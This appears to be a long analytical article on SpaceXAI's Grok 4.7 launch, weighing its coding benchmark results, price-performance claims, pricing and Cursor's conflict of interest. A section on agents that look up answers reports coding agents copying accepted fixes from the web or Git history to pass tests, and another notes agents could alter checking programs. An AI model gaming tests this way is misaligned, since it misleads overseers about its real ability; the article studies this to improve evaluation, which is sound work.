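Researchers usually find out which change helped by running ablations, experiments that leave out one change at a time and measure how much performance drops. SpaceXAI's announcement includes none. Repeating the full training of a 2.1-trillion-parameter model several times would be extremely expensive, but Cursor's experiments with a smaller model and with summaries show that a company can test parts of a training recipe for much less money.

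The published improvement over Grok 4.6 reflects both training and effort settings, because most of SpaceXAI's main table compares Grok 4.7 at xhigh effort with Grok 4.6 at high. On EEBench, an electrical engineering test, Grok 4.7 scores 64% at xhigh and Grok 4.6 scores 53% at high. Grok 4.6's model card also reports a score of 60% at xhigh, so at equal effort the gain from all the training changes together is 4 points instead of 11.

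## Results on CursorBench 4.0 and other long coding tests

SpaceXAI cites results on CursorBench 4.0, DeepSWE v1.1 and Terminal-Bench 4.0 as evidence that the longer training improved Grok 4.7's coding. The model beats Grok 4.6 on all three tests. Compared with Claude Fable 5.1, it ranges from one point ahead on DeepSWE to about 20 points behind on Terminal-Bench.

### How CursorBench works

Cursor built CursorBench after noticing that public benchmark scores no longer matched developers' opinions of new models, according to *Working at the frontier*, Anthropic's profile of the Cursor engineer who maintains the test. People at work often write much vaguer requests than benchmark authors do. One CursorBench task is just a pasted stack trace (the list of function calls under way when a program crashed) and the word "fix". The model has to work out which part of the code is at fault and what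 would count as a repair.

The tasks come from real sessions in Cursor. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) explains that Cursor finds them with Cursor Blame, a tool that traces finished code back to the request that led an agent to write it. Cursor therefore has both the developer's original words and the code the developer kept.

Vague requests make grading harder because several different repairs may be acceptable, and a grader has to pass all of them while failing one that merely hides the crash. TestingCatalog's *Cursor debuts CursorBench-3 to evaluate coding agents* lists correctness, code quality, efficiency and behaviour among the things Cursor assesses. The public table, as the research group Epoch AI describes it, gives each entry only one correctness score, plus the average cost, tokens and number of steps per task. Each effort level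 has its own entry, so one model can appear several times.

Cursor calculates the cost from each model's published prices for input, cached input and output, but its token column seems to leave out input. At xhigh effort, Grok 4.7 averages 70,141 tokens and $6.01 per task. At its output price of $6 per million, that many tokens would cost 42 cents. The other $5.59 must be for input, mostly the history that the harness resends at each of the 88 steps.

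### Why version 4.0 scores are so much lower

The first tasks in CursorBench 3 were edits, bug fixes and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Cursor then added planning, code review and tests of whether a model follows instructions and uses tools well. Version 4.0 added longer problems, including investigations, working out what the user wants, managing jobs and keeping to a design.

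Scores on CursorBench 4.0 are much lower than on version 3.2. In August, Grok 4.6 at xhigh had 70.8% on version 3.2, Claude Opus 5 had 70.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol had 67.2%, according to figures that 24/7 Wall St. reproduced from Musk's post. On version 4.0, the same models at the same settings score 41.4%, 46.6% and 41.7%. Because the same models score lower on the new version, Grok 4.7's 46.3% on it does not indicate a decline from Grok 4.6's 70.8% on the old one.

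Grok 4.6 also went from 0.8 points ahead of Opus 5 to 5.2 points behind it. This fits the sceptics' suspicion that Grok falls further behind as tasks get longer, although Cursor changed the kinds of task as well as their length.

### What each point costs

The table below shows the four models from SpaceXAI's main comparison, Opus 5, and three cheaper models discussed later. The figures are Cursor's own, as of 22 October. Cursor calls the xhigh setting "Extra High".

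| Model and effort | Score | Cost per task | Tokens | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, max | 51.8% | $17.28 | 117,236 | 128 |
| Fable 5.1, high | 49.2% | $9.08 | 58,438 | 77 |
| Fable 5.1, medium | 46.8% | $7.05 | 45,411 | 63 |
| Opus 5, max | 46.6% | $11.95 | 85,384 | 106 |
| **Grok 4.7, xhigh** | 46.3% | $6.01 | 70,141 | 88 |
| Fable 5.1, low | 45.1% | $5.44 | 34,795 | 51 |
| **Grok 4.7, high** | 43.9% | $4.69 | 56,382 | 71 |
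| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 41.7% | $8.23 | 42,944 | 99 |
| **Grok 4.7, medium** | 41.6% | $3.49 | 36,683 | 60 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, max | 41.6% | $2.64 | 52,005 | 98 |
| Grok 4.6, high | 40.4% | $5.20 | 41,387 | 48 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash, max | 36.8% | $0.39 | 56,410 | 118 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, max | 35.9% | $1.03 | 87,284 | 208 |
| **Grok 4.7, low** | 33.1% | $1.58 | 15,677 | 40 |

At medium effort, Grok nearly matches Sol's best score at 42% of the cost. It also comes within 0.3 points of Opus 5's best score at about half the cost.

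The comparison with Fable 5.1 depends heavily on Fable's effort setting. SpaceXAI's launch table uses max, at which a task costs 2.9 times as much as with Grok at xhigh. At medium, Fable still scores slightly higher than Grok and costs only 17% more. Max is an especially poor setting for judging Fable's value because it scores only 0.2 points higher than the next setting down and costs $4.27 more per task.

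### Is Grok 4.7 on the price-performance frontier?

SpaceXAI plotted Grok 4.7 against Fable 5.1, Opus 5, Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 to support its claim to the frontier. The claim holds against those four models at every effort level, because none of them, at any setting, matches a Grok 4.7 score at the same or lower cost.

But Cursor's table has more models than SpaceXAI's chart. Several of the extra models were already out on 21 September, according to the release dates in *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, a leaderboard page from the data company Snorkel AI. The results for each Grok setting with those models included are below.

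- At xhigh, Grok 4.7 is on the frontier. The cheapest way to get a higher score was Fable 5.1 at medium, for $1.04 more per task.
- At high, it is also on the frontier. The next step up was Fable 5.1 at low effort, which costs 75 cents more and scores 1.2 points higher.
- At medium, Muse Spark 1.3, a model from Meta, gets the same 41.6% for about a quarter less.
- At low, Grok is well off the frontier. GLM 5.3 Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores 3.7 points higher at a quarter of the cost, and OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna also scores higher for less.

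SpaceXAI's claim was right for the two higher settings, between about $4.70 and $7 per task. Other models gave better value below that range, and Fable 5.1 scored higher above it. Within the range, Fable at low effort was a close alternative to Grok at xhigh. It scored 1.2 points lower, but cost 57 cents less per task and took 51 steps instead of 88. Cursor warns that small differences in score may not be meaningful, and most of the gaps around this part of the frontier are small.

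Cursor's table has no entry for GPT-6 Astra. In early September, Artificial Analysis rated Astra level with Fable 5.1 on coding, at about 60% of the cost. If the same ratio held on CursorBench at medium effort, Astra would score about 47% for $4.23, and Grok's two remaining settings would fall off the frontier. This is only a guess, since the ratio comes from other tasks, but it shows how much the claim depends on which rivals are included.

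In any case, the claim was out of date the next day, when Claude Opus 5.5 came out. That model scores 56.0% at high effort for $3.97.

### DeepSWE

DeepSWE, a test from the company Datacurve, has 113 programming tasks across 91 open-source repositories (publicly available collections of code) and five programming languages. Epoch AI notes that Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted its solutions to the original projects, so a model is less likely to have seen the answers in training. The agent works without internet access, and each configuration goes through the full set four times.

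A typical task is to add a feature that requires changes to several parts of a program. Datacurve's own solutions average 668 lines of code, compared with 120 in SWE-Bench Pro, an earlier public test. Datacurve audited that test's automatic graders and found an 8% rate of accepting wrong solutions and a 25% rate of rejecting correct ones. For DeepSWE, it wrote each grading program by hand to check what the finished software does rather than whether the code resembles a particular answer.

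SpaceXAI reports scores of 71.0% for Grok 4.7, 72.7% for Sol and 70.0% for Fable 5.1. With 113 tasks, one point is about one task, so the three models are practically level. Grok's lead over Fable is uncertain because different companies' measurements of the same model differ by more than one point. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 67.4% for Fable 5.1, 2.6 points below SpaceXAI's figure.

Differences in harnesses and effort settings may cause some of these disagreements. Datacurve's leaderboard runs every model in the same simple harness, mini-swe-agent, according to the data set's page on Harbor. SpaceXAI does not name the harness used for its own DeepSWE row. Effort can matter even more. In an Anthropic result listed by LLM Reference, one model's score rises from 57.7% at low effort to 68.8% at maximum.

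### Terminal-Bench 4.0

Terminal-Bench tests whether an agent can complete tasks using a computer's command line. Version 4.0 has 66 tasks, many of which are only partly about programming. The tasks can involve machine learning, hardware or scientific analysis, and an agent may have to produce database snapshots, chip designs, mathematical proofs, musical scores or engineering drawings.

The agent typically receives instructions, a time limit and a container, which is a sealed-off environment with its own files and programs. It can use the internet but is told not to look for solutions to that task. When it finishes, the system copies its output to a second container, where a program checks whether the work passes. The containers are separate because an agent that could reach the checking program might alter it instead of doing the job, according to Terminal-Bench.

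For version 4.0, the maintainers raised the time limit to eight hours per task, so the strongest models rarely run out of time. They also removed eight tasks, including two that the latest models solved every time and two that had public solutions. Terminal-Bench lists SpaceXAI and its main competitors, OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai, among the funders of its leaderboard runs.

SpaceXAI reported 38.0% for Grok 4.7, 37.3% for Sol and 57.9% for Fable 5.1. Snorkel AI's leaderboard lists Grok at 37.6%, with a margin of 3.5 points for variation between runs. Grok and Sol are tied, and Fable is about 20 points ahead, or 13 more tasks out of 66, which is far too large a gap to be due to chance.

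Grok 4.7 is not on the price-performance frontier of this test. Its full run cost about $3,700, while Sol got practically the same score for $2,500. GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2% for $3,300, and it cost less than Grok because it used 1.5 billion tokens rather than 5.5 billion. Snorkel AI cautions that these totals don't adjust for different effort settings. Still, a buyer with similar work would have had little reason to choose Grok.

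The improvement over Grok 4.6 is much more impressive. That model scored 20.3%, and Grok 4.5 scored 12.4%, so the company's result on this test tripled in about two months. Of all the coding results, this one best fits SpaceXAI's account of longer training on harder tasks.

### Why Fable's lead is so much wider on Terminal-Bench

DeepSWE no longer separates strong models very well. OpenAI published scores for six models on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 4.0. All six are within seven points of one another on DeepSWE, but they range from 19.1% to 57.9% on Terminal-Bench. The most extreme case is Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is 0.1 points ahead of Opus 5 on DeepSWE and 33.5 points behind it on Terminal-Bench. A tie with Fable on DeepSWE is therefore weak evidence of how Grok will do on harder work.

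Grok 4.5 was only 4.5 points behind Claude Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but 16 points behind on version 3.0, which has harder and more varied tasks. The benchmark's maintainers made the new version partly because the leading models' scores had bunched together on the old one.

Fable must be better either at something that matters more on Terminal-Bench, such as recovering from mistakes, or at the kinds of work that DeepSWE doesn't include, but the published scores don't show which. Task length alone can't explain the gap. Errors do compound over a long job, but if Grok and Fable made ruinous mistakes at the same rate, longer tasks would lower both scores together.

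Some of the difference may come from the harness. Fable 5.1 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, while Grok ran in Grok Build, and limited evidence suggests that Grok Build was the weaker of the two. Seven models in the launch results for Terminal-Bench 3.0 also have a score on version 4.0, and five of them improved. Grok 4.5, the only one that changed harness, dropped from 17.8% in Cursor's command-line tool to 12.4% in Grok Build, the largest fall of the seven. The tasks also changed, and a harness problem of that size would explain only a modest part of the 20-point gap between Fable and Grok. Still, Grok's Terminal-Bench score may not apply in another harness.

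### Comparing Grok 4.7 and 4.6 at the same effort

SpaceXAI compared Grok 4.7 at xhigh with Grok 4.6 at high, which exaggerates the improvement much less in coding than on EEBench. The published gain on CursorBench 4.0 is 5.9 points, compared with 4.9 when both models run at xhigh.

In the launch table, SpaceXAI used high effort for both Grok 4.7 and Grok 4.6 only on DeepSWE, so the 5.8-point improvement there compares the models at equal effort. On Terminal-Bench, more effort would probably not have helped Grok 4.6. Artificial Analysis' Japanese comparison page, *Grok BuildとOpencode*, lists Grok 4.6 at 18% with xhigh effort, slightly below its 20.3% with high effort on the public leaderboard.

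Cursor has since moved to CursorBench 4.1, which changes the instruction-following problems and gives agents a longer time limit. Its table, as of 1 December, allows a second comparison at equal effort. Each cell gives the score and the cost per task.

| Effort | Grok 4.6 on 4.0 | Grok 4.7 on 4.0 | Grok 4.6 on 4.1 | Grok 4.7 on 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 33.4%, $2.25 | 33.1%, $1.58 | 33.1%, $1.76 | 31.5%, $2.73 |
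| Medium | 36.1%, $3.48 | 41.6%, $3.49 | 38.9%, $2.59 | 42.5%, $5.52 |
| High | 40.4%, $5.20 | 43.9%, $4.69 | 41.3%, $4.28 | 46.0%, $6.88 |
| Xhigh | 41.4%, $6.10 | 46.3%, $6.01 | 44.3%, $5.26 | 48.6%, $10.19 |

At medium effort and above, Grok 4.7 scores between 3.5 and 5.5 points higher than Grok 4.6 on both versions. At low effort it is no better, and possibly a little worse. This is plausible because its extra training went into working longer, and the low setting cuts the work short.

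Grok 4.7 costs about the same as its predecessor or less on version 4.0, but on version 4.1 it costs at least 55% more at every setting and more than twice as much at medium. SpaceXAI's claim that Grok 4.7 is on the price-performance frontier depends on the version 4.0 costs. Cursor did not include Fable 5.1 or Opus 5 in version 4.1, so the September comparison cannot be repeated with the newer figures.

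The longer time limit doesn't explain the whole change. At low effort, Grok 4.7 took about as many steps on version 4.1 as on 4.0 and wrote slightly fewer tokens, but its average cost rose 73%. The increase must come from the input, either because the model read more text at each step or because Cursor's system could reuse less of it at the cheaper cached rate. Cursor's changelog doesn't explain the increase, and until someone does, the cost figures for Grok 4.7 on either version are less reliable than the scores.

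Paying for xhigh makes more sense for long coding jobs than for other work. Grok 4.7 scores 2.4 points higher at xhigh than at high effort on CursorBench 4.0, but on the general Intelligence Index it scores 35 at both settings, according to Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI*.

### The rival missing from the coding rows

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 18 days before Grok 4.7, but SpaceXAI left it out of every coding row. SpaceXAI may have had an innocent reason to omit it from the CursorBench row, because Cursor had published no GPT-6 results even by December. It had no such excuse for the other two rows, because OpenAI had published Astra's scores on the same versions of both tests when it announced the model.

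| Test | Grok 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 71.0% | 72.7% | 70.0% | 74.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 38.0% | 37.3% | 57.9% | 57.9% |

The first three columns are from SpaceXAI and the last is from OpenAI, so small differences mean little. Adding Astra to SpaceXAI's table would hardly have changed the comparison on DeepSWE, but it would have changed the one on Terminal-Bench considerably. With Sol as OpenAI's only entry, Grok appears just ahead of OpenAI and well behind one very expensive model from Anthropic. With Astra added, Grok is about 20 points behind both companies' best models. On launch day Musk ranked SpaceXAI third in agentic coding, which was a more accurate summary than his company's table.

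### Artificial Analysis' coding index

In the most useful outside check, Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks*, Grok 4.7 at xhigh scores 42 on version 2.1 of the Coding Agent Index when running in Grok Build. The index is the plain average of three tests, and Artificial Analysis runs each task three times.

FrontierCode-AA 2.0 differs most from the tests SpaceXAI chose. It consists of 132 private tasks from Cognition, set in real open-source projects. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* explains that the agent passes if a maintainer of the project would accept its change. This is stricter than requiring working code, because a change can work and still be unacceptable, for example if it duplicates a function the project already has. Grok 4.7 scores 30.

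The second test is Terminal-Bench 4.1, which has the same 66 tasks as version 4.0 but revised checking programs. Grok scores 32, several points below its result on version 4.0. The third is SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, which has 124 technical questions in which the agent has to explain code instead of changing it. Grok scores 63.

Claude Fable 5.2, which came out after Grok 4.7, scores 58 on the whole index, with 49 on FrontierCode, 64 on Terminal-Bench and 62 on the questions. So Grok is about as good as Anthropic's newer model at understanding existing code, but worse at carrying out tasks. This also makes it less likely that Grok's weakness is reading large amounts of code. The average cost per task was nearly the same, $15.35 for Grok and $15.47 for Fable 5.2, so Grok has no price advantage to offset its lower score.

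GLM 5.3, a model from Z.ai that anyone can download, is a closer match. Artificial Analysis gives it 40 on the same index, two points behind Grok. Grok scores higher on writing changes that maintainers would accept, 30 to 21, but GLM scores higher on Terminal-Bench, 40 to 32. GLM came out in August, five weeks before Grok 4.7.

Grok 4.7's score of 42 on this index is lower than the 47 Grok 4.6 had on an older version because the index now includes a harder test. The 47 was an average of 65% on DeepSWE, 18% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 58% on the technical questions. Artificial Analysis has since replaced DeepSWE with FrontierCode, on which all of these models score much lower.

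## Whether Cursor can grade its owner's model fairly

SpaceXAI's headline coding result for Grok 4.7 comes from a test that its sister company Cursor writes, runs and marks. Cursor also helped to train the model, and SpaceX, which owns both businesses, gains if programmers choose Grok over its rivals. Even if nobody alters a score, Cursor decides which tasks go into the test, what counts as a good answer and when to release a new version of the test, and honest people can make those choices in ways that suit the model they know best.

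It has also already gone wrong once, apparently by accident.

### Cursor's source code in Grok 4.5's training

When Grok 4.5 came out in July, Cursor left CursorBench out of its launch charts. Cursor explained in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that the training data had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of the source code for Cursor's own product. It acknowledged that this gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, but said that the exact effect was unclear and that it had removed the data for future models. Cursor does list Grok 4.5 in its CursorBench 3.2 table, with an asterisk and much the same warning.

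The product's source code matters because the test questions are about it. According to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?*, the requests and finished code in the benchmark come from Cursor's own engineers. If the snapshot dated from before a given change, Grok 4.5 would have been familiar with the code, which helps a lot when the whole request is an error message and the word "fix". If it dated from after the change, the model had seen the answer. Cursor did not say which was the case, and both could be true for different tasks.

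The snapshot is separate from the trillions of tokens of Cursor data deliberately used to train Grok 4.5. Cursor promised to remove only the snapshot. Its post does not say whether the other data excluded sessions by Cursor's own engineers, the source of the test questions.

Cursor's note came out two months before Grok 4.7 and does not name it, but Grok 4.7 is one of the "future models" the note refers to. Grok 4.7 also has a new base, so it did not start from a network that had already learned from the snapshot. If Cursor did what it promised in the note, Grok 4.7 should not have the problem. Cursor puts no warning on Grok 4.7 in its table for version 4.0.

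Grok 4.6 is a more doubtful case. SpaceXAI lists it as a fine-tuned version of Grok 4.5, and deleting files from a data set does not remove what a network has already learned from them. Even so, SpaceXAI included CursorBench 3.2 in its launch charts for Grok 4.6, and Musk celebrated the model's first place on the benchmark a week after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor. Grok 4.6 led by 0.3 points, a margin that an inherited advantage too small to notice could have produced.

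### Reasons to trust the scores

If Cursor were rigging its leaderboard, Grok 4.7 and Cursor's own model would presumably rank higher. In Cursor's December table, Grok 4.7 is eighth of 12 models, counting each at its best setting. Cursor also publishes costs, which show that Grok costs $10.19 per task, while Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 scores practically the same for $1.14. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, was 69th of the 77 entries in the table for version 4.0. Cursor also disclosed the snapshot itself, in a launch post where it could have printed a flattering score instead.

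The tasks are also good. In one, the user blames the wrong part of the program, and the model has to notice the mistake. When Claude Fable 5 scored suspiciously well, Cursor's staff read its working on the hardest tasks and concluded that it hadn't cheated. Anthropic called Cursor "an unusually neutral judge" because it supports every major model. But Anthropic wrote this in an article promoting Fable 5, which had just set a record on CursorBench, so it had an interest in presenting Cursor as fair.

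Cursor supports every major model, which gives it a commercial reason to be fair, although a weaker one than when it was independent. Its customers pay for Claude as well as Grok and can see when a recommendation is bad.

### What outsiders cannot check

In May, the agency Digital Applied (2026) complained that Cursor did not say how many tasks CursorBench 3.1 contains, did not let anyone download them and did not publish the harness. Without the tasks and the harness, nobody else can repeat the test. Other sites that carry the results use Cursor's own measurements, so they do not independently confirm them. Epoch AI takes its figures from Cursor's leaderboard, and LLMReference (2026) republishes them as Cursor reports them.

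There is a good argument for keeping the tasks private, because models can learn published ones. Privacy keeps Anthropic and OpenAI from training on the test, but not Cursor, which has the code and trains models. It also prevents outsiders from checking whether SpaceXAI has trained on the test.

Familiarity with the harness is harder to judge. Every model on CursorBench works inside Cursor's software. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) points out that SpaceX can now tune Grok and that software together, which rivals can't do to the same extent. The size of this advantage varies widely. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability* cites one comparison in which three harnesses running Claude Opus 4.5 differed by only 17 problems out of 731, and another in which changing the harness raised the same model's score from 42% to 78%.

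Whether that familiarity is unfair depends on who is reading the score. A programmer who works in Cursor all day benefits from a model that fits it, so it is fair for CursorBench to count that benefit. A company that runs Grok in its own harness through the API may not benefit.

Cursor also chooses what to measure. It has released two new versions of its benchmark since SpaceX took over, 4.0 and 4.1, and eight models have scores on both. Between 4.0 and 4.1, at their best settings, Gemini 4 Argon gained 3.6 points, Grok 4.6 gained 2.9 and Grok 4.7 gained 2.3, while none of the other five gained more than 0.3. The revision therefore helped Grok slightly, but it helped a Google model more and made Grok 4.7 look much more expensive, so favouring the owner seems an unlikely motive.

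Ownership can also distort a leaderboard by driving a competitor off it. On 28 August, OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would not supply future models to Cursor, because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of use. This probably explains why GPT-6 Astra is missing from the table. On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that Cursor now offers the whole GPT-6 family. The cutoff therefore no longer justifies leaving Astra off the leaderboard, and if it stays off for long, the omission will look deliberate.

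### Agents that look up the answer

Cursor's best argument for its own test is a study of flaws in public ones. Benchmark authors often take a bug that a real project fixed years ago, restore the broken code and ask a model to fix it. The original fix is still on the web, and it may also be in the project's Git history, the record of every change to the code, if the authors forgot to remove the later entries.

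Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (June 2026) describes how often agents look up the answers to coding tests. Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro, a public test of software repairs. The auditing model was shown the problem and everything the agent did, but not whether the attempt passed. In 57% of the attempts, Opus found the accepted fix or the repaired file online and copied it almost word for word, and in 9% it found the fix in the Git history. Of its successful repairs, 63% came from looking up the answer.

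Cursor then ran the test again with the old history deleted and the internet blocked, except for sites that supply standard software packages. The share of problems Opus 4.8 solved at maximum effort fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor also published the result for its own model, Composer 2.5, which fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, the largest drop on that test in the study.

A model that looks up an answer may still be able to work it out. Opus retrieved the fix for about 55% of all the tasks (63% of 87.1%), but its score fell by only 14 points when retrieval was blocked. It must have been able to solve most of those tasks without the fix, and looked it up because that was easier.

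The cheating changed the order of the models as well as the scores. Among the 18 combinations of model and effort that Jain lists for SWE-bench Multilingual, a related test, Composer 2.5 ranks ninth under the normal conditions and last under the strict ones. Opus 4.6, an older model, lost less than a point on either test, so comparing old and new models under the normal conditions would have exaggerated the progress.

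The exact figures depend on the setup. Agents cheated more when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping, and the maintainers of SWE-bench have since removed the later Git history that some agents had used. But shortcuts do seem to inflate scores. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (Vaughan, 2026) describes separate controlled experiments by Zheng and colleagues that found the same problem on SWE-Bench Pro.

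A score on any coding benchmark means little unless the people who ran the test explain what the agent could reach while it worked. DeepSWE does well on this point because its agents work offline. Terminal-Bench relies more on trust because it only instructs its agents not to look for solutions. CursorBench uses private code, so there is no public fix to find, but Jain does not explain whether Cursor also removes later changes from that code's Git history.

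### Grok's place on Cursor's test and on other people's

If Cursor's test favoured Grok, Grok would regularly place higher on it than on tests that outsiders run. If that advantage came from having seen the old tasks, it should also shrink when Cursor replaces them. The table below gives Grok's place on each pair of tests among a limited set of models. The SWE-Bench Pro row covers Grok 4.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and the DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench rows cover the four models in SpaceXAI's launch table, including Grok 4.6. The other rows cover every model with a score on both tests, using the August results for Agents on Rails.

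| Model | CursorBench version | Place on CursorBench | Outside test | Place on outside test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 3.2 | 2nd of 3 | SWE-Bench Pro | 3rd of 3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 3.2 | 1st of 8 | Agents on Rails | 5th of 8 |
| Grok 4.6 | 4.0 | 4th of 5 | Agents on Rails | 3rd of 5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 4.0 | 2nd of 4 | DeepSWE v1.1 | 2nd of 4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 4.0 | 2nd of 4 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 2nd of 4 |
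| Grok 4.7 | 4.0 | 5th of 6 | HANDBOOK.md | 4th of 6 |

On CursorBench 3.2, the results look just as they would if the test were biased. In the scores handyai collected in *Model Drop*, Grok 4.5 was 4.5 points behind Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro but 4.4 points ahead on CursorBench. SWE-Bench Pro is a poor measure, for the reasons Jain gives, but Grok 4.5 also did relatively worse on DeepSWE, where it was 17 points behind Fable 5, compared with less than four on CursorBench. In the August scores from Ruby on Rails (2026), Grok 4.6 was behind Opus 5, Kimi K3, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it beat all four on CursorBench 3.2.

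The pattern disappears on version 4.0. Grok 4.6 does slightly worse on Cursor's test than on the Rails one, and Grok 4.7 does no better on Cursor's test than elsewhere. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* reports results on HANDBOOK.md, which tests whether agents follow company policies in office work. That makes it a loose comparison, but the results cover six models at the same effort settings Cursor used. Grok 4.7 ranks higher on HANDBOOK.md than on CursorBench.

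Counting each effort level separately, 27 entries have scores on both versions 3.2 and 4.0 of the benchmark. Grok 4.6 at xhigh effort lost the most between versions, 29.4 points. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, lost 28.4, and Opus 5 lost between 21 and 23.4, depending on effort. This is what one would expect if models trained with Cursor had some special help on the old tasks. It isn't proof, because GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort lost 28.9 points and presumably had no such help, and the new tasks are also longer, which may have lowered scores.

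Ranks are a crude measure, especially with only three or four models, and comparing score gaps with those on two outside coding tests gives mixed results. Grok 4.7 is only 0.3 points behind Opus 5 on CursorBench 4.0 but roughly 15 points behind it on Terminal-Bench, according to scores OpenAI has published, which could be a sign of bias. Against Fable 5.1, however, Grok does worse on Cursor's test: it is 5.5 points behind on CursorBench but a point ahead on DeepSWE.

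Even independent tests disagree a good deal. Luu notes in *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7* that DeepSWE puts OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 well ahead of Opus 4.8, while Senior SWE-Bench puts Opus 4.8 ahead of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. Luu doesn't find either result believable as a summary of how good the models are. Since independent tests can differ by that much, comparing ranks will reveal a bias in CursorBench only if it is large.

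A small bias in Grok's favor would be enough to affect SpaceXAI's main claim. Grok 4.7 at xhigh was on the price-performance frontier only because it scored 1.2 points more than Fable 5.1 at low effort, which was cheaper. If Cursor's test inflated Grok's score by 1.5 points, xhigh was not on the frontier. The high setting has a larger margin, about 2.3 points.

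## Price, speed and the cost of a finished task

SpaceXAI charges the same token prices for Grok 4.7 as for Grok 4.6, and these are much lower than what Anthropic and OpenAI charge for their best models. But on long tasks, the total cost depends more on how much text the model rereads than on how much it writes.

### The full price list

In its announcement, SpaceXAI gives only the starting prices. Digital Matters takes the rest from the company's documentation for developers.

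| Price per million tokens | Prompt under 200,000 tokens | Prompt over 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Input | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| Cached input | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| Output | $6.00 | $12.00 |

Customers who need SpaceXAI to process their requests inside the United States pay 10% more. A fast variant has twice the output speed at twice the price. SpaceXAI offers it only in Cursor and Grok Build, so companies that build their own software on the API can't use it.

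Franzen (2026), in *Grok 4.7 pairs coding gains with the same affordable pricing*, lists the same input and output prices on launch day, as does the software company Mem0 on 25 September. Both give the price of the fast variant in Cursor as $4 for input and $12 for output, but Franzen applies it to up to 256,000 tokens of input and Mem0 only below 200,000.

The higher rates for long prompts apply to the whole request, including the first 200,000 tokens. A prompt of 190,000 tokens with 10,000 tokens of output costs 38 cents for the input and 6 cents for the output, or $0.44. A prompt of 210,000 tokens with the same output costs 84 cents and 12 cents, or $0.96, which is more than twice as much for about 11% more input. If the job can be split in half, two requests with 105,000 tokens of input and 5,000 of output each would cost $0.48 in total.

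An agent can cross the 200,000-token threshold without anyone intending it, because the harness resends a longer history at each step. In a hypothetical 50-step job, each step adds 6,000 tokens to the prompt, including 1,000 that the model writes. SpaceXAI bills the new text at the full rate and the rest as cached input. The prompt passes 200,000 tokens at step 34. The first 33 steps cost $2.18 and the last 17 cost $4.79, for a total of $6.97. If the harness instead replaces the history with a 10,000-token summary after step 30, the job costs about $3.05, including the cost of writing the summary.

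SpaceXAI has also raised the price of cached input, although its headline prices haven't gone up. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted in August that Grok 4.6 charged $0.50 per million cached tokens, compared with $0.30 for Grok 4.5. If an agent sends a 100,000-token prompt, of which 5,000 tokens are new, and gets 1,750 tokens back, that step costs 6.8 cents at Grok 4.7's prices, nearly 40% more than the 4.9 cents it cost at Grok 4.5's.

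### Half the price of which models?

SpaceXAI's slogan, "twice as fast, at half the price of comparable models", doesn't name the comparable models. The table below shows prices per million tokens for several possibilities. The August prices are from Artificial Analysis. SpaceXAI gives the prices for Claude Fable 5.1 and the September price for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Actu Alt Plus' *xAI casse les prix de l’IA* (2026) gives those for GPT-6 Astra. The other prices are from Franzen.

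| Model | Date in 2026 | Input | Output | Output price as a multiple of Grok 4.7's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 21 September | $10.00 | $50.00 | 8.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 22 September | $10.00 | $50.00 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 August | $5.00 | $30.00 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12 August | $5.00 | $25.00 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21 September | $4.00 | $20.00 | 3.3 |
| **Grok 4.7** | 21 September | $2.00 | $6.00 | 1.0 |
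| Qwen3.8-Max | 21 September | $2.00 | $6.00 | 1.0 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 September | $1.40 | $4.40 | 0.7 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 21 September | $1.25 | $4.25 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 21 September | $0.75 | $3.75 | 0.6 |

The last column also shows that Grok 4.7 can write about 4.2 times as much as Opus 5 before its output costs more. For Sol, the figure is about 3.3 times at the September price, and it was five times before Sol's price cut.

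"Half the price" is accurate for Sol's input, but Grok costs less than half as much as Sol for output and less than half as much as the more expensive models. Grok has no price advantage over Qwen3.8-Max, and it costs more than GLM 5.3, which is only two points behind it on Artificial Analysis' coding index. Gemini 3.8 Flash's current price is temporary. From January 2027, Google will charge $1.50 for input, which is still less than Grok, and $7.50 for output, which is more.

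As of 1 December, Artificial Analysis still listed Grok 4.6 at $2 for input and $6 for output. It gave medians of $2 and $10 for models in the same price bracket, so Grok's input price equals the median and its output price is 40% below it.

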